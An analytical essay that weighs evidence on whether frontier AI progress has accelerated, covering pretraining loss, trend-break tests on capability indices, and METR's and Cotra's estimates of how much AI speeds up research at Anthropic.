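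The figures could also contain a measurement error, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. If, for illustration, the new tokens were 5% longer, an equally good model would have a 5% higher loss per token, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal about 0.86 with the old tokens. That could hide progress in 2024, but it can't explain a fall in 2026 among models that use the same tokens. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact in the shape of the curve, but thezvi considers this unlikely.

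Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of release date. If the recent models lie on the curve for earlier models, OpenAI only used more compute, but if they lie below it, methods or data improved. Separating the effect of methods from that of data would take a further experiment, such as training old and new methods on the same data.

### How much of capability loss can capture

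Ivanov also estimated how much progress is not reflected in loss, by predicting a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date, with a linear relationship for each. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress came without any improvement in loss.

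Since loss and release date improved together, a regression can't separate their effects very reliably, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. But the result, like the OpenAI record, indicates that loss and later training are partly independent sources of capability. 机器之心 adds that METR found no comparable acceleration in the ECI when OpenAI's losses began to fall faster. A forecaster who assumed that progress was seven times faster because loss fell seven times faster would be badly wrong.

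Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, in part because it can forecast how strong a model will be before the later stages of training. He mainly objects to using it to limit AI development. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Developers might also respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could make models less safe.

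Loss would become less trustworthy once developers had a reason to keep it high. They could change the final phase of pretraining or use a different training objective, which would raise the loss without harming the finished product. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, however capable the model is. Progress on a composite index is harder to hide, because a developer would have to make the product worse or lie about its results. Kaplan therefore proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding measures taken after all training, including a capability index.

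## Whether public measures show that progress has sped up

The best ECI scores have risen faster since 2024, and METR's time horizons have been doubling more quickly. But any noisy series has stretches that look steeper than others, so someone looking for a change of pace will usually find one. Researchers therefore fit several curves to the same scores and check whether allowing a change of pace improves the fit by more than chance would explain.

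### Fitting one line or two

The usual test for a trend break compares two descriptions of the index score S at time t:

One line: S = a + s t

Two lines: S = a + s t + d max(0, t − τ)

The two-line model has slope s until the date τ and slope s + d afterwards, and the lines meet at τ. A computer tries thousands of dates for τ, finds the best-fitting pair of lines for each, and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared errors.

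Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because setting d to zero turns them back into a single line. A fair comparison has to charge for the extra flexibility. Two common ways to do so are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of parameters. Lower AIC and BIC scores are better. One line has two parameters and two lines have four, counting the date of the break. With 17 data points, the extra parameters add 4 to the AIC and 5.7 to the BIC, so adding a break has to cut the squared error by 21% to get a better AIC score and by 28% to get a better BIC score.

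Epoch AI ran this test on the 17 models that set a new record on the ECI, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. The best-fitting date for a break was 8 April 2024.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

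The break cut the squared error by 42%, lowering the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. The data support two lines 13.5 times as strongly as one by the AIC, and 5.7 times as strongly by the BIC. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, two lines had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

This is fairly good evidence that the pace changed, but much weaker evidence of when it changed. The oldest scores are also very uncertain. For example, Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from January 2022, scores 110 with an interval of 94 to 127. However, Epoch AI says its conclusions change little when it excludes models from before 2023.

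Both criteria probably penalize the break date too little, because they count it as one ordinary parameter. Searching through 5,000 dates gives many more chances to mistake random noise for a change in slope than fitting an ordinary parameter does.

### How soon an acceleration would show

Ho and colleagues measured how often a search for acceleration goes wrong by running it on simulated data with a known answer. In a typical run, they simulated 600 models spread over ten years, whose capabilities rose in a straight line until 2027 and then twice as fast. They gave each model noisy scores on a random quarter of 30 simulated benchmarks, estimated capabilities from those scores alone, and fitted two lines to the frontier. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes passed a set threshold.

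With moderate noise, the method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it eightfold made detection take about four times as long. Fourfold and eightfold accelerations were only slightly easier to detect than a twofold one. Detection came 27% sooner when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

The method's speed comes with a high rate of false alarms. On synthetic data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Suppose an analyst sees a 20% chance that the pace of progress has just doubled, and the method never misses a real doubling. At the average false-alarm rate, an alarm would raise that probability only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

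The method also found a break in the real data in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase was the largest acceleration in the record, but it fell just short of the twofold threshold.

In practice, detecting a speed-up would probably take longer than two to three months. Epoch AI publishes a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model, and in mid-2026 its upper edge was about 5 points above the trend line. If progress doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, it would take about five months for a typical new record to exceed that edge. Companies may also keep a model private for weeks or months before outsiders can test it.

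### A sudden break or a continuous bend

A single trend break and a continuous acceleration can look almost identical in past data but lead to very different forecasts. For example, one hypothetical index might gain 8 points a year for two years and 16 points a year after that, while another starts out gaining 6 points a year and its pace rises by 3 points a year every year.

| Points gained after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years | 8 years |
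|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One break after year 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 80 | 112 |
| Continuous acceleration | 7.5 | 18 | 31.5 | 48 | 90 | 144 |

In the first four years the indices never differ by more than 2 points, which is less than the uncertainty in most individual ECI scores. Four years later they are 32 points apart. A new training method that every company adopts could produce the first index, while a feedback loop in which better AI keeps speeding up research would produce something like the second.

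Epoch AI's test of the 149 models could not distinguish a sudden speed-up from a gradual one, because it compared a fit of two lines only with a single line, not with a smooth curve. Ho and colleagues also looked for a single break, and they acknowledge that real accelerations might be more continuous.

In April 2026, Epoch AI addressed this gap in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* by comparing eight curves.

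| Curve | What happens to the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Single line | It stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Reasoning models and other models each have their own constant pace, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with an optional break | It stays constant or changes once |
| Line with a logarithmic term | It rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | It rises by the same amount each year |
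| Power law | It rises as a power of the time elapsed |
| Exponential | It rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | It rises without limit as a certain date approaches |

Epoch AI ranked the curves by how well they predicted models released after the data used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the curve's errors over the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. A curve that follows noise in the early data predicts the later models poorly, so this method does not require choosing a penalty for extra parameters.

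The study covered four measures. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the third from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and a mock version of a competition for American high-school students. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

Progress accelerated on the first three measures. The curve that predicted best overall used separate trends for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models starting with a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure. Epoch AI counted a curve as close to the best if it predicted best in at least 5% of trials that left out individual models or short stretches of data. The study is good evidence that progress since 2023 hasn't followed a single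 straight line, but it doesn't establish which accelerating curve is right.

On WeirdML V2, a single line predicted best. Its rules may explain the difference. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. The study also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break in the trend.

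The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers have concentrated their efforts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated on work that is harder to check. The agreement between the three measures is therefore weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems, even apart from Lewis's worry that newer benchmarks distort them in similar ways.

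### Whether reasoning models caused the break

The April 2024 date is evidence against the idea that reasoning models caused the acceleration. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024, after the end of the 90% interval for the break.

Part of the mismatch arises because the two-line test forces the lines to meet, so it can't represent a sudden jump. Epoch AI's September 2026 update uses separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the other. If we extend the reasoning line backwards, the two cross in early February 2024. A jump in September 2024 can therefore look like a change in slope several months earlier.

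But models without reasoning also sped up. Their best score barely moved from GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5), then rose by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's rate of 6 points a year for these models averages the flat year and the fast one. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about 5 points either way, and GPT-4 may have been unusually far ahead of its time, so the flat year could be partly an accident. Still, reasoning probably doesn't explain all of the speed-up.

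AI help with research is an even less likely cause of the 2024 break. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that the acceleration came at least 18 months before AI coding tools were good enough to speed up researchers at AI companies. Popst's date for when the tools became useful is only anecdotal, but even a much earlier date would fall after April 2024. Popst also suggests that the faster pace may be temporary, because companies were expanding expensive new methods from a very low starting point. Reinforcement learning is one such method, since its share of training compute can grow quickly only while it is small.

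By the summer of 2026 the reasoning line had not started to bend upward, as it should have if a feedback loop had since taken hold across the industry. The frontier gained about 15 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and gained at about the same rate between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Every record in that period lies within about 2 points of a straight line. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster from February 2026, but this had no visible effect on the line.

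### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress on the AECI, Anthropic's own index, or about 8 points at the earlier pace of 15.5 points a year.

The slope implied by one new model depends almost entirely on where the faster line starts. Anthropic calculated that progress rose to 28.8 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier pace, if the line starts at Claude Opus 4.5, and to 67.4 points a year, 4.3 times the earlier pace, if it starts at Claude Opus 4.6. The second slope depends on little more than the gap between two models.

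On the public index, the same model looks close to trend. Outside observers converted its AECI score to about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, which Todd thinks is slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend line was at about 159.5 that week, and the top of its 90% interval was 164.

These results are compatible because Anthropic had been behind the frontier trend. Claude Opus 4.5 scored more than 4 points below it in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 2 points below it. A score near 161 was therefore a large improvement for Anthropic but only a small one for the industry.

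However, the conversion is rough. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks are internal, and few models have results on both the internal and the public ones. Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more coding and other agentic tasks, and that mathematics has more influence on the upper end of the public index.

Todd considers four explanations for the jump. The jump could be a fluke, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Anthropic could have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. The model could have learned general skills for long tasks, which would make further progress on such tasks superexponential. Or AI could already have made Anthropic's researchers about three times as fast. Todd finds luck, catching up and a large training run the most plausible, and thinks AI was not yet helping researchers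 enough to explain a jump of this size. Anthropic also credited the advance to human research.

The main public clue to Mythos Preview's size is its price, which was about five times that of earlier models and suggests that it was about five times as large. For illustration, suppose that training compute also rose fivefold. At 4 to 6 index points per e-fold, this would add 6 to 10 points. Two months of normal progress accounts for nearly 3 of the 8 points in the jump, so the larger model could easily explain the other 5.

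A jump of this kind brings later progress forward. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, Anthropic could afford another fivefold increase in the size of its training runs after about 14 months, or somewhat sooner as chips get cheaper, but it could not afford one every two months.

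However, a high price can also reflect scarce chips or a large profit margin, and direct estimates of compute are also unreliable. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed from Anthropic's total supply of chips that the company used about 10^27 operations, which would be roughly in line with the long-run growth of the largest training runs. McCandlish later said that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26, so the guess could be more than ten times too high, although Mythos Preview may have been an exception. A tenfold error in compute corresponds to 9 to 14 index points, more than the entire jump, so outside estimates can't show whether compute caused it.

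Todd proposed checking whether the model's 80% time horizon reached six hours, which would mean about six months of progress in two months. METR later estimated it at 3 hours 6 minutes. Measured from the one hour Todd gives for Claude Opus 4.6, that is about four months of progress, so the model was still ahead of schedule, but by much less than if it had reached six hours.

Todd also proposed checking whether the next major releases scored above the ECI trend. Claude Fable 5 was half a point above the trend in June, and Claude Opus 5 was 2 points below it in July. Anthropic's progress had sped up, although the pace of the frontier had not changed. Anthropic's best public score rose by 7 points in the six months from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, and by 12.5 points in the next six and a half months, to Claude Fable 5. Among Opus models alone, the pace rose less, from about 14 to 17.5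 points a year, so some of the gain may come from Anthropic's new line of models.

The evidence now favours a sustained increase in Anthropic's rate of progress over a one-time jump alone. METR later found that the pace of progress on the AECI had roughly doubled, which is close to the lower of Anthropic's two early estimates and far below the higher one.

The industry's frontier may also have begun to speed up. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, at the upper edge of the 90% interval that Epoch AI had projected from its September data. If the trend had not changed, a new record would score that high only about one time in 20. But Epoch AI switched the index to its Bayesian method on 4 November, so the score and the projection come from different versions of the index. Scores for a few more models under the new method should show whether the slope has changed.

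### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind also tracks its models on an internal capability index. In October 2026, it reported that the index had risen at a steady rate and that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

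A month later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug successor systems, not that AI does so alone. The article also links this help to faster releases of new Gemini models.

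Both accounts could be true. As Naam argues, developers may need better AI just to keep up the current pace, so AI could have contributed a lot to the recent gains without making the index rise faster.

A company can release models more often without making faster progress. If it goes from releasing a model every six months to releasing one every three, its newest model is on average six weeks more up to date. At 14 points a year, that is a one-time gain of less than 2 points.

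Epoch AI's September data contain no Gemini 4 models, but they are consistent with Google's October account of the period before Gemini 4. Google's smaller Flash models gained 11 points in the eight months to December 2025 and about 5 in the next eight. Flash models are built to be cheap as well as capable, so they are an imperfect guide to Google's best models.

To support Kavukcuoglu's remark, Google DeepMind would have to estimate how fast its index would have risen without help from AI. The company can't get that estimate from the index's trend line, whether the line is straight or bent.

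## What caused the speed-up measured at Anthropic

Measuring how much AI adds to a company's progress requires estimating how fast the company would have advanced without AI. METR tried to make this estimate for Anthropic, using internal data that AI companies rarely show to outsiders.

### Eleven weeks of access

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

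Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. The baseline is Anthropic's pace of about 15.5 points a year between March 2024 and October 2025.

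| Estimate of the pace since October 2025 | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1–2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic gained about 29 points a year. The range of estimates across methods is wider than the statistical interval, and its lower end shows hardly any acceleration. METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or because other developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. METR also warns that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, and that models are running out of room to improve their scores on Anthropic's benchmarks.

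Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up, with the same pace of progress before and after it. The public models alone would leave that possibility open. Adding the newest of the unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7, the figure in a recent Anthropic document, to 1.9.

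METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would have advanced at a pace of 1.2 without it. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

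Outside readers cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed this material because it could speed up other developers. Publishing it might not settle the question, because much of it had several plausible interpretations, according to METR.

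### The August risk report

The size of the speed-up matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

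METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had by 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Even with three more months of data, METR's interval for the AECI ran from 1.5 to 2.8. The dispute over the August report is therefore mostly about whether "not yet" gave the public a fair idea of an estimate so close to the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

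### From doubled progress back to faster researchers

Cotra took no part in METR's assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She starts from its conclusion that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, and works backwards to estimate how much AI must have sped up the researchers.

AI has not made Anthropic's training compute grow faster, so the extra progress has to come from better methods. By the same arithmetic as in the first worked example, compute multipliers must grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. AI's share affects the result considerably. With METR's figure of 80%, and if compute and better methods each supplied half of the old pace, methods would contribute 0.7 times the old pace without AI and 1.5 times with it, a ratio of only 2.1.

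The next step is to infer labour from discoveries. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so research effort is proportional to √(LK), where L is labour and K is compute. If K is unchanged, doubling research effort takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

The square comes from assuming equal weights. If labour has two-thirds of the weight, as one estimate for OpenAI suggests, the required uplift falls from 4–9 to about 3–5. If labour can't easily substitute for compute, the required uplift is larger and may be impossible to achieve.

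Finally, faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep up the new pace. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 for this reason, and stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower. She compares an uplift of 10 to each researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. Ten times as many employees would add much less, because people in large teams duplicate each other's work and wait for one another.

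Cotra's assumptions allow a rough check on the figure of 10. Suppose that labour and experimental compute had been growing steadily, at rates that add up to g, and that this growth was just enough to offset the growing difficulty of new ideas. If AI then makes multipliers grow m times as fast, the labour uplift that it must provide after t years is

U = m² exp((m − 1) g t)

The factor m² is the uplift needed on the first day. After that, ideas get harder to find m times as fast as before, while growth in staff and compute still offsets only the old rate. AI labour has to offset the rest, so its growth rate must be higher by (m − 1)g. For illustration, the table assumes that staff grow 1.6-fold a year and compute grows fourfold.

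| Growth of compute multipliers | Uplift needed at first | After 3 months | After 6 months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 4 | 6 | 10 | 26 |
| 2.5 times as fast | 6 | 13 | 25 | 100 |
| 3 times as fast | 9 | 23 | 58 | 370 |

Cotra's uplift of 10 corresponds to about six months at the lowest of these speeds, or about two months at the middle one. If AI labour alone had doubled Anthropic's progress for the whole year from October 2025, the uplift would now be far higher than 10. More plausibly, AI became the main cause only recently, which agrees with METR's view that other factors mattered more at the start. AI might also help researchers get more from each experiment, which would reduce the labour needed. The adjustment for harder ideas is the least certain part of the calculation, since it can multiply the answer by anything from 1 to 40.

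### What staff and code output suggest

Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is close to the figure of about 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report. This agreement is reassuring only if people can judge their own uplift. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) in May thought AI had made their work about three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR expects this kind of gap because people who use AI take on extra tasks that are quick but not very valuable. If the staff's figure of 12 describes speed, the uplift in useful research is probably smaller.

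METR had already warned against relying on such answers. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that calibrated answers are hard to get.

Outside estimates from the spring were much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, which came out just before the announcement of Mythos Preview, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. The estimate covers only engineering, so the speed-up for all research work would have been smaller.

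Code output is a less subjective starting point. In July, Kwa used Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output to estimate the labour uplift. In the simplest model, code and all of a researcher's other work count equally, and AI helps only with the code, so the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that this estimate hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work, provided researchers divide their time sensibly.

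The estimated uplift changes more if the new code is worth less. If AI uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same job, the eightfold increase in code is equivalent to a 4.4-fold one, and the uplift falls to 2.1. Researchers also use AI to write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand, which is probably worth less too. But the model leaves out AI's help with reading, planning and interpreting results, and including it would raise the estimate.

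The table below applies Cotra's first two steps to Kwa's figures to estimate how much total progress they would produce. It assumes that compute and better methods contributed equally to the old pace. It doesn't account for new ideas becoming harder to find, so the last column is slightly too high.

| Evidence | Labour uplift | Growth of compute multipliers | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code output in late 2025 (2.5-fold) | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
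| Code output in early 2026 (5.8-fold) | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Code output in spring 2026 (8-fold) | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Staff reports in autumn 2026 | 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

On these numbers, coding agents account for little of the acceleration in late 2025, when the AECI had already started to rise faster. By the spring they account for about a third of a doubling. For AI to account for most of a doubling by October, the uplift from coding agents must have grown several-fold over the summer, or AI must have become a great help with other work. This is possible, because Anthropic released much stronger models in those months, but the public evidence for it is mainly the staff's own impressions.

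### Reasoning training that arrived late

The weakest step in Cotra's inference is the premise that AI caused the doubling, which depends on METR's judgement and on evidence that Anthropic redacted. If something else caused most of the doubling, the required uplift falls towards 1.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposes such a cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that began in 2024. nostalgebraist finds that the rough doubling of the industry frontier's pace in 2024 came from an acceleration of OpenAI's models, which then led the field. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. That change is visible on the public index without any internal models. In both cases, progress was roughly linear before and after the speed-up.

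OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, and Anthropic caught up with OpenAI, so the frontier did not become four times as fast. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's acceleration should need a different explanation, since both could have come from scaling up reinforcement learning for reasoning, with Anthropic doing so about a year later.

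Reinforcement learning could have had a large enough effect to explain the speed-up. o3 beat GPT-4o by 22 points, largely because of reinforcement learning, and a gain of that size would account for more than a year and a half of the extra progress from Anthropic's faster pace. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is also consistent with this explanation, because its baseline includes OpenAI's earlier acceleration.

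METR's finding about compute does not rule out this explanation, because a company can shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning while its total training compute grows at the same rate as before. METR saw data on reinforcement learning and on compute for each kind of training, so it could have looked for such a shift, but Anthropic redacted its reasons for crediting AI.

Two other facts suggest that late reasoning training does not fully explain the speed-up. First, Anthropic's earlier pace was already faster than was typical before reasoning models. At 15.5 points a year, it equalled the industry's pace after the 2024 break and was nearly twice the industry's previous pace of 8.3. Second, Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored almost exactly on the company's existing trend. Points on the AECI and the public index differ slightly,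 so the comparison of paces is rough, but Anthropic's speed-up seems to have required more than the boost from reasoning training that OpenAI had already received.

Anthropic's pretraining loss has also fallen about twice as fast since April 2026. A developer measures this loss before reinforcement learning begins, so more reinforcement learning can't directly reduce it. Something in pretraining has therefore improved too, which might be due to AI assistance, bigger models or better data. The change in slope is estimated from only a few models.

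METR's account and nostalgebraist's are closer than they first appear. METR attributes much of the late-2025 acceleration to factors other than AI, and reasoning training is an obvious candidate. Cotra's summary also allows for a mix of causes at the start, and credits AI mainly with keeping the pace high afterward. They disagree mainly about whether the pace would have dropped by now without AI's help.

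One reason to expect a drop is that reinforcement learning's share of compute can't keep rising forever. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that time horizons, then growing about tenfold a year, would grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute.

Growth in Anthropic's index has not slowed yet. Seth Lifland (2026) pointed out in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Kaplan's December article mentions an internal model with an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. One commenter calculated that the score of Anthropic's best internal model had risen 4.5 points in about two months, a rate of 27 a year, and another judged the new score to be on trend. The scores come from slightly different versions of the index, and two months is a short period. Still, the faster growth has now lasted more than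 a year, which is long for a one-time boost.

### A jump plus a smaller change of slope

METR fitted a change of slope to the AECI, but the chart might also contain a jump, because Mythos Preview was apparently much larger than earlier models.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) uses Claude to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. One version follows the largest model family at each date, first Opus and then Mythos, with a jump between them. The slope after the jump is 1.63 times the slope before it. Another version delays the change of slope until ten weeks after an early Mythos Preview existed, to give researchers time to benefit from the model. In that version, the later slope is 1.69 times the earlier one.

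Both results lie inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so a jump reduces the acceleration but does not remove it. The difference matters more for the inference about labour, because the required uplift is the square of the speed-up in methods. If compute and methods contributed equally before, and progress is 1.63 times as fast instead of twice as fast, the required uplift at the start falls from 9 to about 5.

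Leaving Mythos out gives the opposite impression, because the Opus models alone have recently improved by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line. They can't keep up that pace for long, or the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suspects that Anthropic distils its Opus models from Mythos, which would let Opus catch up without new discoveries, but this seems to be only a partial explanation.

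The chart also has fewer independent data points than it seems to. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay infers that each pair came from the same pretrained model. The two scores in each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new pace. If a lucky pretraining run raised one score, it would have raised the other too, so counting them as independent makes the trend look more certain than it is.

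Any speed-up from AI would also be delayed, because researchers need time to learn to use a new model well and more time to train its successor. dprkay guesses that better pretraining methods take three to six months to show up. By that estimate, if AI caused a speed-up that began in October 2025, the cause was systems that Anthropic was using in the first half of that year, when coding agents were far weaker. This again suggests that AI was not the original cause.

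dprkay's own conclusion is that METR is right about the current pace but that it is recent, and that for much of 2026 Anthropic was progressing about 1.5 times as fast as before. A slope that rose from 1 to 1.5 and then to 2 would look more like the feedback loop than a single break does. With scores this noisy, however, one straight line, two lines or three could all fit.

Hiring is another possible cause. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, two mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and one as among the two biggest. But hiring would cause an acceleration only if the number or quality of researchers rose faster than before, since growth at the old rate would support only the old pace. METR's public report does not show that this happened. Another researcher favoured a factor unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

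### The comparison with OpenAI

Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if AI assistance is speeding up Anthropic, it should also speed up other companies that use similar models in similar ways. OpenAI published data in November showing that its researchers had increased their use of AI about tenfold since July, and that each contributor was changing about eight times as much code. Yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising. Grendel1209 concludes that these data count against METR's view of Anthropic.

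The flat number of experiments is good evidence that writing code faster does not produce proportionally more research, but weaker evidence about the pace of discovery. If chips are scarce, researchers can't run more experiments by working faster, but they can choose and design them better. In Cotra's model, an uplift of 10 can double overall progress even though AI provides no extra compute for experiments.

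OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026, but this may not be a second case of the acceleration seen at Anthropic. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years, and could apply a backlog of human discoveries and a large supply of unused compute in quick succession. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended this period as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation.

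A similar backlog at Anthropic could have produced part of the Mythos jump, but it could not keep the slope high for long, because a company can use up a backlog only once.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful data would be reinforcement learning's monthly share of Anthropic's training compute. If that share rose steeply from late 2025 and has since levelled off while the index kept its faster pace, late reasoning training can't be the main cause of the current pace. If the share is still rising steeply, late reasoning training remains a plausible main cause. Anthropic could publish the share relative to a starting value of 100, without revealing how much compute it has.

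Scores at fixed compute would also help identify the cause. Each quarter, Anthropic could train a small model with its latest methods, using the same number of operations every time, and report both the pretraining loss and the score after reinforcement learning. A jump that came from larger models would not appear in this series. Late reasoning training would raise the final score but leave the loss on its old trend, while AI that speeds up research in general should improve both.

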